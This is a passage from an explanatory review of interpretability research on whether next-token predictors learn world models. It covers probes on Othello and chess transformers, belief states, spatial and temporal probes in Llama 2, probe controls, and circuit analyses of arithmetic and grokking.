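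To compare what the models had learned, Yuan and Søgaard fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how closely the mapped activations matched the other model's in direction. Pairs of models scored between 69% and 97%, where 100% is a perfect match. This seems weaker evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, although Yuan and Søgaard consider it stronger. The models they compared had seen only 20,000 games, and the ones trained on random games still chose an illegal move at least a quarter of the time. Such models can hardly have represented the board accurately. Two networks that read the same list of moves could also have similar activations because both encode the recent moves.

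Li and colleagues also trained an Othello-GPT on championship games. It chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and even the more powerful probe got at least 9.4% of the squares wrong. Either models learn the board less well from human play than from random play, or about 140,000 games are too few to learn it from.

### Chess and the skill of the players

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that there had been too few human Othello games. He trained transformers on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many games as in the larger Othello collection. The networks read standard chess notation (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3) one character at a time. The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the chess program Stockfish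 at its weakest setting, which has a rating of roughly 1300. In a sample of 100 of the network's games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

Karvonen's linear probes identified whether a chess square was empty or which of twelve kinds of piece it held, with 99.6% accuracy on the trained network and 74.7% on an untrained one. Training on human games can therefore be enough for a network to encode the board. The size of the dataset probably explains much of the difference between the two Othello-GPTs, although chess and Othello differ in other ways.

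To intervene, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move, subtracted the vector for that piece from the activations, and sampled five new moves. The subtraction raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92%. Without it, most of the illegal moves occurred because the network still moved the piece. The method was not very precise, however. In the example Karvonen illustrates, deleting one pawn also made the probe's readings for the other pawns less distinct.

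Human games also differ from random ones because they reflect the players' skill, which the transcripts never state. A linear probe could tell whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy on the trained network, compared with 69.3% on the untrained one. Karvonen then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and called the difference a "skill vector". Adding it raised the network's score against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the score to 11.9%.

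Adding the skill vector had a much larger effect when each game began with 20 random moves, raising the network's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that these games look like games between very weak players, so a network trained to predict the next character continues them in the same style. His probe did classify 99.4% of them as low-skill. If he is right, the network had encoded something about the people who produced the data, and it could play better from these positions than it normally did.

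### Predicting a process with hidden states

In chess and Othello, the list of moves determines the position, but other sequences can leave the state uncertain. The best possible predictor then needs the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for belief states in transformers trained on hidden Markov processes. At each step, such a process outputs a token and moves to its next hidden state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

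One of their examples repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Its three hidden states are "0 comes next", "1 comes next" and "a random bit comes next". An observer who joins at an unknown moment gives each state a probability of one third. Let $\eta$ be the list of these probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}$ be a table with the probability of outputting $x$ and moving from each state to each other state. After seeing $x$, the new belief is

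$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the first token is a 1. With the states in the order given above,

$$\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right)\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&1\\\tfrac12&0&0\end{pmatrix}=\left(\tfrac16,\,0,\,\tfrac13\right)$$

The entries add up to ½, and dividing by ½ gives (⅓, 0, ⅔). The 1 was twice as likely to be the fixed 1 of the cycle as a random bit. A random bit follows the fixed 1, and a 0 follows the random bit. The table gives the beliefs after a few short sequences.

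| Tokens seen | 0 comes next | 1 comes next | Random bit comes next | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in one case and is usually 1 in the other. A model that kept only its prediction of the next token would lose this difference.

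Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and outputs A, B or C, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Each new token maps the whole triangle to a smaller region inside it, and later tokens repeat this within the smaller regions. Shai and colleagues could calculate the fractal from the process before looking at any network.

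They trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64 activations to the three belief-state probabilities. The mapped points formed the predicted fractal. A map from 64 numbers to three might be flexible enough to produce the fractal by chance, so they also fitted the map to 20% of the data and applied it to the other 80%, where the fractal was still clear. When they assigned the belief states to the wrong sequences, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, which makes it unlikely to come from the architecture alone.

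In Mess3, different belief states give different next-token predictions, so this experiment can't show whether the network encodes more than the next-token prediction. To test this, Shai and colleagues used a process that outputs two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they are equal. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. They measured how far apart the network places each pair of belief states. The true distances between the beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation ($R^2=0.95$), while distances between the next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. The network had therefore encoded differences between belief states that affect only tokens after the next one.

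The researchers found these distinctions in the combined activations of all layers, but not in the last layer alone. That makes sense, because the last layer only has to produce the next prediction.

### Walkers on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses a world in which the exact position is easy to calculate, but some different positions have the same next-step probabilities. A walker starts at the centre of a square grid, takes 20 steps left, right, up or down, and has to finish at a fixed point. The networks are given only the first few steps. If the walker must return to the centre and is four squares to the right of it after six steps, 41% of the 14-step routes back begin with a step left, 13% with a step right, and 23% each with a step up or down. These probabilities depend on the position and the number of steps remaining, but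 not on the order of the earlier steps.

In one version, obstacles block left and right moves from three squares: the centre square and the squares two steps to its left and right. The walker can only go up or down from each of them, with equal probability, but its likely later moves differ. The trained transformers reached the lowest possible loss, and their activations still separated the three positions. Immediately after the first attention step, in which a transformer combines information from different positions in the sequence, the activations encoded the walker's average displacement per step and the time elapsed. When the researchers instead predicted the activations from three numbers for displacement and time, those numbers accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation, so the network contained little besides position and time at this point.

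Attention gives nearly equal weight to all the steps so far, and the network encodes opposite steps as opposite vectors. A step to the left therefore cancels a step to the right, and the average is proportional to the displacement. Calculating the position this way takes so little computation that discarding it would save little, even where the next step doesn't require it. Later layers convert the position into the probabilities for each version of the task.

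The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM. These networks reached the same loss, and probes could also recover position and time from them, but both were mixed with other information and never formed a separate stage. Any optimal predictor of these walks has to track position in some form, but how clearly a network separates position from other information depends on its architecture.

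### How training rewards more than the next token

Training adjusts each parameter according to the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with that parameter. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) split the gradient into three parts to explain why transformers encode facts that the next token doesn't require. For example, a disc on C4 may have no effect on which moves are legal after move 10, but three kinds of training signal can still affect whether the network encodes it at that point.

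The *direct* signal comes from predicting move 11. Encoding this disc doesn't help with that prediction, so the direct signal doesn't reinforce it.

A training signal can also come from later positions. When the network predicts move 16, its attention can draw on the activations it computed at move 10. If the disc on C4 matters by then, the error on move 16 also trains the network to encode the disc at move 10. Rofin and colleagues call this pre-caching.

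The last signal comes through the parameters, which a transformer shares across all positions. If a calculation that tracks C4 improves the predictions after move 30, training strengthens that calculation, which then also runs at move 10.

Together, the three parts make up the whole gradient:

$$\nabla L=\nabla L_{\text{direct}}+\nabla L_{\text{later positions}}+\nabla L_{\text{shared parameters}}$$

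Researchers can block two of them. *Myopic training*, introduced in earlier work, stops errors at later positions from affecting the activations at earlier ones. The network can still use earlier activations at later positions, but training doesn't adjust them for that use. To block parameter sharing, Rofin and colleagues gave the network one set of parameters for the first part of a sequence and another for the rest.

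They first tried this on artificial sequences. In one task, the first ten letters are random, and the next ten all come from the letters that appeared most often in the first ten. During the first half, knowing which letter has appeared most often so far doesn't help predict the next one, because each is random. Ordinary networks encoded this information anyway. Networks with both routes blocked encoded it least reliably, and opening either route improved the probe's results. In a harder version, the second half consists of the letters that most often followed an A. To solve it, a two-layer network must first record at each position whether the previous letter was an A, then use that information later. Networks with the route through later positions blocked never learned this task.

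For Othello, Rofin and colleagues counted a disc as relevant if flipping it would change the set of legal moves. Linear probes recovered the irrelevant discs too, but less accurately than the relevant ones, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. They then repeated the training run with the same starting parameters and game order. At each update, they measured how much each part of the gradient moved the activations towards the final encoding. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals, with larger numbers meaning a larger contribution.

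| Source of the signal | Relevant discs | Irrelevant discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Through later positions | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Through shared parameters | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct signal clearly helped the network encode the relevant discs but had no measurable effect on the irrelevant ones. The network learned to encode those through the other two routes, apparently more through shared parameters than through later positions. This would explain why a network might group boards with the same legal moves, the next-token coarsening that Vafa and colleagues describe, but still keep some of the differences between them. However, these results come from a single network and cover only the 16 central squares.

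Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Ordinary models reached an average loss of 2.53, compared with 3.29 for models with the route through later positions blocked. The blocked models therefore typically gave the correct token less than half the probability that the ordinary ones did. However, probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about equally well on both, so simple grammar evidently doesn't need this route. Tracking how far into the story a passage came did seem to depend on it.

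Blocking the route also prevents a network from learning calculations in which one attention step prepares information for another, as in the task with the letter A, so the higher loss doesn't show that ordinary models plan ahead. In Gemma 2, a larger language model, Rofin and colleagues switched off individual features and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. Features with relatively large effects on later predictions contributed less than others to predicting tokens several places ahead.

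### What a closed world makes easy

These experiments show that next-token prediction can teach a network more than which tokens tend to occur together. Networks trained only on Othello or chess moves encoded the board position, and altering the encoded position changed their predictions accordingly. The work on hidden states and grids is evidence only that networks encode such information, not that they use it, but it extends the finding to distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token.

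Yuan and Søgaard present their results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's argument that form doesn't suffice for meaning. Othello is a favourable case for that conclusion because the rules treat a square such as E3 only in relation to other squares, and millions of transcripts reveal those relations completely. In Bender and Koller's story, an octopus that learns language from messages on an undersea cable has to know what people can do with a coconut, which the messages may not contain.

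Games also give a network an unusually strong incentive to track the state. Almost every Othello move depends on the position, so losing track of the board raises the network's loss repeatedly. A fact about the world may affect only one word in a long document, in which case tracking it would lower the loss very little. The amount of data also matters. The networks that represented the board most accurately had seen millions of games under a few fixed rules, and researchers tested them mostly on more games of the same kind. The grid-walker researchers acknowledge that they did not test their networks on data from a different distribution. Karvonen points out that chess lacks the ambiguity of natural language.

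Finally, a game's state can be described completely and correctly, and researchers can use that description to label the data for a probe. Li and colleagues still chose labels that kept them from finding a simple encoding. Nobody can write down the full state of the world behind an ordinary text, so researchers who probe a language model have to pick individual facts, such as a city's location or a variable's value.

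## Probing models trained on text and code, and what a probe can prove

Researchers can use a city's latitude and longitude or the year a historical figure died as labels for a probe, because these facts are easy to look up.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected six sets of names and titles, including 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures. They fed each name by itself to base versions of Meta's language model Llama 2 and recorded the activations at its last token. A linear probe then had to predict the coordinates or the date. Training the probe meant finding the weights $W$ that minimize

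$$\lVert Y-AW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

where $A$ holds the activations and $Y$ the correct answers. The second term penalizes large weights, which limits how much the probe can memorize. The table gives $R^2$ on names that the probe had not seen, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| What the probe predicts | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
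|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, whole world | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Coordinates, United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Coordinates, New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Publication date, news headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Probes with a hidden layer improved $R^2$ by at most 0.02 over linear probes and often did worse, so a linear probe can recover whatever the activations contain about place and time. Asking for a place's coordinates in the prompt hardly changed the fit, but putting ten random tokens before the name made it worse.

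Gurnee and Tegmark raise an objection to their own result. Suppose the activations record only which country a place is in. The probe could assign every French place the coordinates of the middle of France and still score well, because places in different countries are usually much further apart than places in the same one. The model would then supply only each place's country, and the map would come from the labels used to train the probe.

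To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark retrained the probe, leaving out one country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives 50%. For the largest model, the figure rose from 7.1% to 16.4% when the place's country was left out. For New York, leaving out a borough raised it from 26.2% to 43.3%, close to guessing. For historical figures, leaving out a century raised it only from 11.5% to 11.9%. The probe typically put an omitted country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model encodes position, since it might instead encode membership in regions that don't follow national borders.

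### A map from word counts

A rough map of the United States can be recovered from newspaper text. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, used latent semantic analysis, which starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses it to 300 numbers per word. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. They used the similarities between the numbers for the names of 50 large American cities to arrange the cities on a plane, then compared the result with the real map. The correlation was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities from memory, their average map scored 0.56. Unlike the students, the method recovers only relative positions, so it can't tell north from south.

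Gurnee and Tegmark knew of such work but thought the correlations were fairly weak and the cities too few. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, therefore reran their analysis on the places and people in their released data, using static word vectors instead of activations. Each word has one fixed vector of 300 numbers, computed from the words that tend to surround it in a large collection of text. The vector for a name is the average of its words' vectors, and no network processes the name. The probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

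That is well below Llama 2, but an average over words can't distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz also tried vectors that each correspond to one Wikipedia article. These matched Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, on coordinates and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on year of death. However, they covered only 63% of the historical figures. Llama 2's advantage over the word vectors was mostly in getting the country or century right. Every representation, including Llama 2's, ordered items poorly within a country or century. This makes the objection about country membership more serious than the test with missing countries suggested.

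Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why word counts produce maps and timelines. Static word vectors approximately reproduce a score for each pair of words:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_iP_j$ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. The score is 0 when two words co-occur as often as chance predicts, 1 at three times that rate and −1 at a third of it.

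Suppose the name of each season has a score of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite season. The score then depends only on how far apart two seasons are, a property that Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. These vectors reproduce every score as an inner product:

$$\text{spring}=(1,0),\quad \text{summer}=(0,1),\quad \text{autumn}=(-1,0),\quad \text{winter}=(0,-1)$$

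Spring and summer give 1×0 + 0×1 = 0, and spring and autumn give −1. The four points lie on a circle in calendar order, although the scores don't explicitly include that order.

For any number of words, the same symmetry makes each component of the vectors a wave along the calendar, timeline or map, and the slowest waves are the largest. On a timeline, the slowest wave runs from one end to the other, so a linear probe can read an approximate date from it, and each faster wave adds detail. With $r$ components, the squared error shrinks roughly as $r^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. Quadrupling the number of components therefore cuts the squared error to about a quarter on a timeline and about half on a map. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

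They then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia counts, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Their explanation is that the time of year affects a large part of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. If word $i$ is most common at time $t_i$, its frequency at time $t$ is

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big(1+g(t-t_i)\big)$$

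where $g$ is largest at zero. Averaging over the year gives co-occurrence rates that depend only on $t_i-t_j$. With enough seasonal words, the 144 deleted entries hardly matter. A handful of seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" didn't work.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends this account to categories and subcategories, using the finding that words close together in WordNet, a database of such relations, co-occur more often. These derivations concern fixed vectors in simple models, but *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines how real language models transform their representations from layer to layer. It finds that the average pattern of attention correlates strongly with word co-occurrence,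 which may be why word counts still shape the representations of large models.

### What the word counts explain

The work on co-occurrence suggests that a language model can learn representations that reflect the real world by learning statistics, which Gurnee and Tegmark had presented as alternatives when they asked whether models learn only "superficial statistics". Words for winter occur together because winter influences what people write, so a model that fits the co-occurrence counts learns something about the process that produced the text. Co-occurrence could therefore explain how the map in Llama 2 arises without refuting that it exists. Gatti et al. (2022) argue similarly in *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that people may not need spatial computation to form a geographical map.

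The account does refute a stronger reading, that a successful probe shows the network went beyond word associations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require that the same kind of simple probe fail on the raw input, and here a probe on a fairly simple summary of the input already gets more than halfway to Llama 2's result. Even the remaining gap may overstate what the network adds beyond word associations, because Llama 2 was trained on more text than the static vectors were and can learn richer associations from it.

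A map derived from text also reflects who wrote the text. In Louwerse and Zwaan's study, the map from the *Los Angeles Times* had larger errors for western cities than the maps from the two New York papers. If a language model's map comes from the same source, we should expect similar distortions.

Associations between words can't explain everything a model might encode, though. "The book is to the left of the cup" and "the cup is to the left of the book" contain the same words, so their averaged word vectors are identical. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) uses sentences like these, with 61 objects and six spatial relations, to probe a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for the objects' positions. It reports that the model encodes them linearly. The model was instruction-tuned, however, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of next-token prediction.

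### Program states that the training text leaves out

The order of instructions also matters in a computer program. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a network from scratch on programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an 8×8 grid with obstacles. Their version had five instructions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text contained five pairs of grids, followed by a program that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The training set had 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions. The text never showed the grid partway through a program. After training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

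While the network was writing, probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The average accuracy was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for one with two hidden layers. Accuracy rose during the second half of training, together with the share of correct programs.

As with the move lists in Othello, the activations might hold only a list of the instructions so far, which a powerful probe could learn to interpret from its training labels. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing the meaning of the instructions. Suppose the robot faces north and the network has written "turn right, move". The robot is now one square to the east. If "turn right" and "turn left" swap meanings, the same program puts it one square to the west. Jin and Rinard reran all the programs under the new meanings and trained a new probe to predict the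 new positions from the old activations. The new probe should do as well as the old one if the activations held only a list, but worse if they held the robot's position under the original meanings, because it would have to convert that position to the new one.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
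| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse under the new meanings, so Jin and Rinard reject the idea that the activations are only a list and conclude that the network encodes at least part of what its program does. The strongest probe's accuracy fell only slightly, and it still scored 76.1% with meanings the network had never encountered. An accuracy of 82.3% would therefore have been weak evidence without the control. We also can't treat the 76.1% as the probe's own contribution, because a probe can sometimes calculate the new position from the real one. After the swap, for instance, it often only has to mirror the real position.

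The control has weaknesses too. When all five instructions are reassigned, four of them turn the robot instead of the original two, so its direction is harder for any probe to track. The swap avoids this problem. But in both versions, the "after" grids in the prompt show where the robot ends up only under the original meanings, so the original probe might also do better on a network that merely copied information from the prompt.

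Jin and Rinard also report that the network encodes states its program hasn't reached yet, but the evidence for this is thinner. Two instructions ahead, their best probe was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for assuming that nothing would change. One instruction ahead, the probe did worse than this assumption, at 79.2% compared with 83.9%.

The experiment is still relevant to Bender and Koller's claim that a learner can get meaning from code and its tests only if a developer equips it to interpret the tests. The pairs of grids are a kind of test, and no developer had equipped this network to interpret them.

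### How much of a score belongs to the probe

Controls for probes go back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an older language model built from LSTMs, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control, they gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same for every occurrence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing one for each word. Hewitt and Liang call the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones *selectivity*.

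| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer of ELMo | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, second layer of ELMo | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units, first layer of ELMo | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units, first layer of ELMo | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% on the real labels, but it also got 92.8% on meaningless ones, so its high score is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. The linear probe was almost as accurate on the real labels and much worse at memorizing. The control also complicates comparisons between layers. Probes predict parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second, but this may be only because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

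Random labels would not have worked for Jin and Rinard, because a control has to preserve whatever the probe might be exploiting. A probe with a perfect list of instructions could calculate every real robot position by itself and still fail to predict random ones, so its failure on the control would not show that the model had calculated the real positions.

Researchers also disagree about what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random-label control is unlike language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same random label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A probe can look up a random label using only the word's identity, which the activations contain. *Information-Theoretic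 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the activations, so a probe that needs a lot of effort to reach its accuracy gets a worse score.

Newer studies design the control to test for a specific suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations from a worked solution would succeed when transplanted. Activations from early in the solution succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

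A good control doesn't protect against a poor choice of labels. The Othello probes failed to distinguish black from white because the network encoded "mine" and "yours" instead. Similarly, suppose a researcher numbers the seasons from 1 to 4 and fits a linear probe to the circle of vectors above. The best fit is $2.5-x-y$, which gives 1.5 for both spring and summer and 3.5 for both autumn and winter. The researcher might conclude that the model doesn't distinguish spring from summer or autumn from winter, although its vectors separate all four seasons perfectly.

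A high probe score also does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Gurnee and Tegmark say this about their own probes, and to address it they changed the activity of single neurons, a method from the study of circuits.

### Probes on new data

Researchers usually test a probe on new examples from the dataset it was trained on, where any accidental pattern in the training examples is likely to recur. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used probes on language models to predict how well a writer had mastered a foreign language. The average score fell from 0.587 on texts from the collections used in training to 0.379 on texts from other collections, only 0.043 above a simple baseline. According to the paper, the probes may have relied on cues such as the language and topic of a text.

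In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested linear probes that separate true from false statements. The probes still mostly worked when the style of language changed, but their performance dropped much more when they were tested on a different collection of questions, even when both collections came from exams.

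Such a failure can occur even when the information is present. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They often failed on a new kind of task, but a linear probe trained on that task could still do well. The information was present in both cases, but its relation to the activations had changed. This is roughly what one would expect if Li, Viégas and Wattenberg are right that general-purpose models have only "local" world models. Each probe may also have found a different cue that happened to correlate with correct answers in its own dataset.

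## Circuit studies of how models compute their answers

Circuit analysis tries to show how a network computes an answer. Using a probe to find the answer to a sum in the network's activations doesn't show this. Researchers look for the *circuit*, the small set of a network's parts that produces a certain kind of answer, and test it by removing or altering those parts. If the network follows one general procedure, the circuit should contain its steps. But a network can instead use many *heuristics*, rules that each work on a limited set of inputs.

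### Tracing a subtraction

In a transformer, attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and layers of neurons process each position separately. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated which of these parts matter when a base model completes a prompt such as "226 − 68 =". They studied four models, mainly the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

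They first ran the model on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its activations. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activations of a single attention head or layer with the saved ones. This is called activation patching. If the part matters, the model should now give less probability to 158 and more to 38. They scored the effect as

$$E=\frac12\left[\frac{P^*(38)-P(38)}{P(38)}+\frac{P(158)-P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

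where $P$ is the probability before the replacement and $P^*$ the probability after it. Suppose the replacement raises 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The two fractions are 2 and 1, so the effect is 1.5. A part with no role would score 0.

Only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied one of the numbers or the operator to the position of the equals sign. The layers of neurons in the second half of the network did most of the remaining computation at that position.

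To check this circuit, Nikankin and colleagues left it intact and replaced the activations of every other part with their averages over all the arithmetic prompts. The averages carry no information about the particular sum. Let $S$ be the model's score for the correct answer divided by its highest score for any token. The *faithfulness* of the circuit is then

$$F=\frac{S(\text{circuit})-S(\text{nothing})}{S(\text{whole model})-S(\text{nothing})}$$

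where "nothing" means that every part has been averaged. The result was 0.96 on average over the four basic operations. This isn't an accuracy, because a correct answer can come close to the top score and still lose to another number. The prompts were also limited to sums that the model gets right, so the circuit explains its successes and not its mistakes.

### Addition on a circle

Neel Nanda, who also led the linear-probe study of Othello-GPT, worked out the complete method a much smaller network uses. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a one-layer transformer learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The numbers ran from 0 to 112 and then started again at 0, so 100 + 20 gave 7.

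The trained network turns each number into an angle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes $360°\times ka/113$. With $k=14$, each unit is a turn of about 44.6°, so 100 ends up at 140.2° after going round the circle 12 times, and 20 ends up at 172.0°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are −0.77 and 0.64 for 100, and −0.99 and 0.14 for 20. It then combines them with the identities that schoolchildren learn for the sum of two angles:

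$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta=(-0.77)(-0.99)-(0.64)(0.14)=0.67$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta=(0.64)(-0.99)+(-0.77)(0.14)=-0.74$$

These are the cosine and sine of 312.2°, which is also the angle of 7. Subtracting 113 needs no separate step because turning by 113 units leads back to the same point.

The network scores every possible answer $c$ by the cosine of the difference between the angle of the sum and the angle of $c$. For 7, the difference is zero and the score is 1. But eight units at this frequency make almost exactly one full turn, so 15 gets nearly the same score. The network distinguishes 7 from 15 by adding up the scores from five frequencies. With equal weights, the totals for three candidates are as follows.

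| Candidate | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The deletions are the more important evidence, because someone determined to find sines and cosines might find them in many networks. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any of the five frequencies from the network's output, the loss rose considerably, but when they deleted everything else, it fell by 70%. They also removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines, two for each frequency. This raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives every answer the same probability.

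### The delayed jump in accuracy

The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of the training pairs right but still failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

Since Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them earlier in training. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training pairs without using these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it increasingly relied on them, although its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. Its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only in the next stage, when it lost the memorized answers, so the general procedure had been forming for thousands of passes before ordinary tests could detect it.

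The network switched from memorizing to the trigonometric method because of weight decay, a common addition to training that keeps shrinking the parameters. Both methods fit the training pairs, so this inductive bias, not the training loss, determined which one the network learned. The trigonometric method needs smaller parameters than a list of memorized answers, and networks trained without weight decay or something similar never switched to it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the process as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one.

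The loss in this experiment also covered only the answer after the equals sign, whereas a language model's loss covers every token of its text. A language model also has to use the same parameters to handle arithmetic, grammar and everything else. The experiment shows that a transformer can find a general procedure when it learns to predict one token, but not that training on text usually has this result.

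Denoising can lead to the same procedure. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model on modular addition, using images instead of number tokens. The model grokked too, and in the simplest version, with one fixed image per number, it used the same trigonometric identities. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that different training settings produce different circuits, but argues that they all carry out one abstract algorithm.

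### Number patterns in Llama 3

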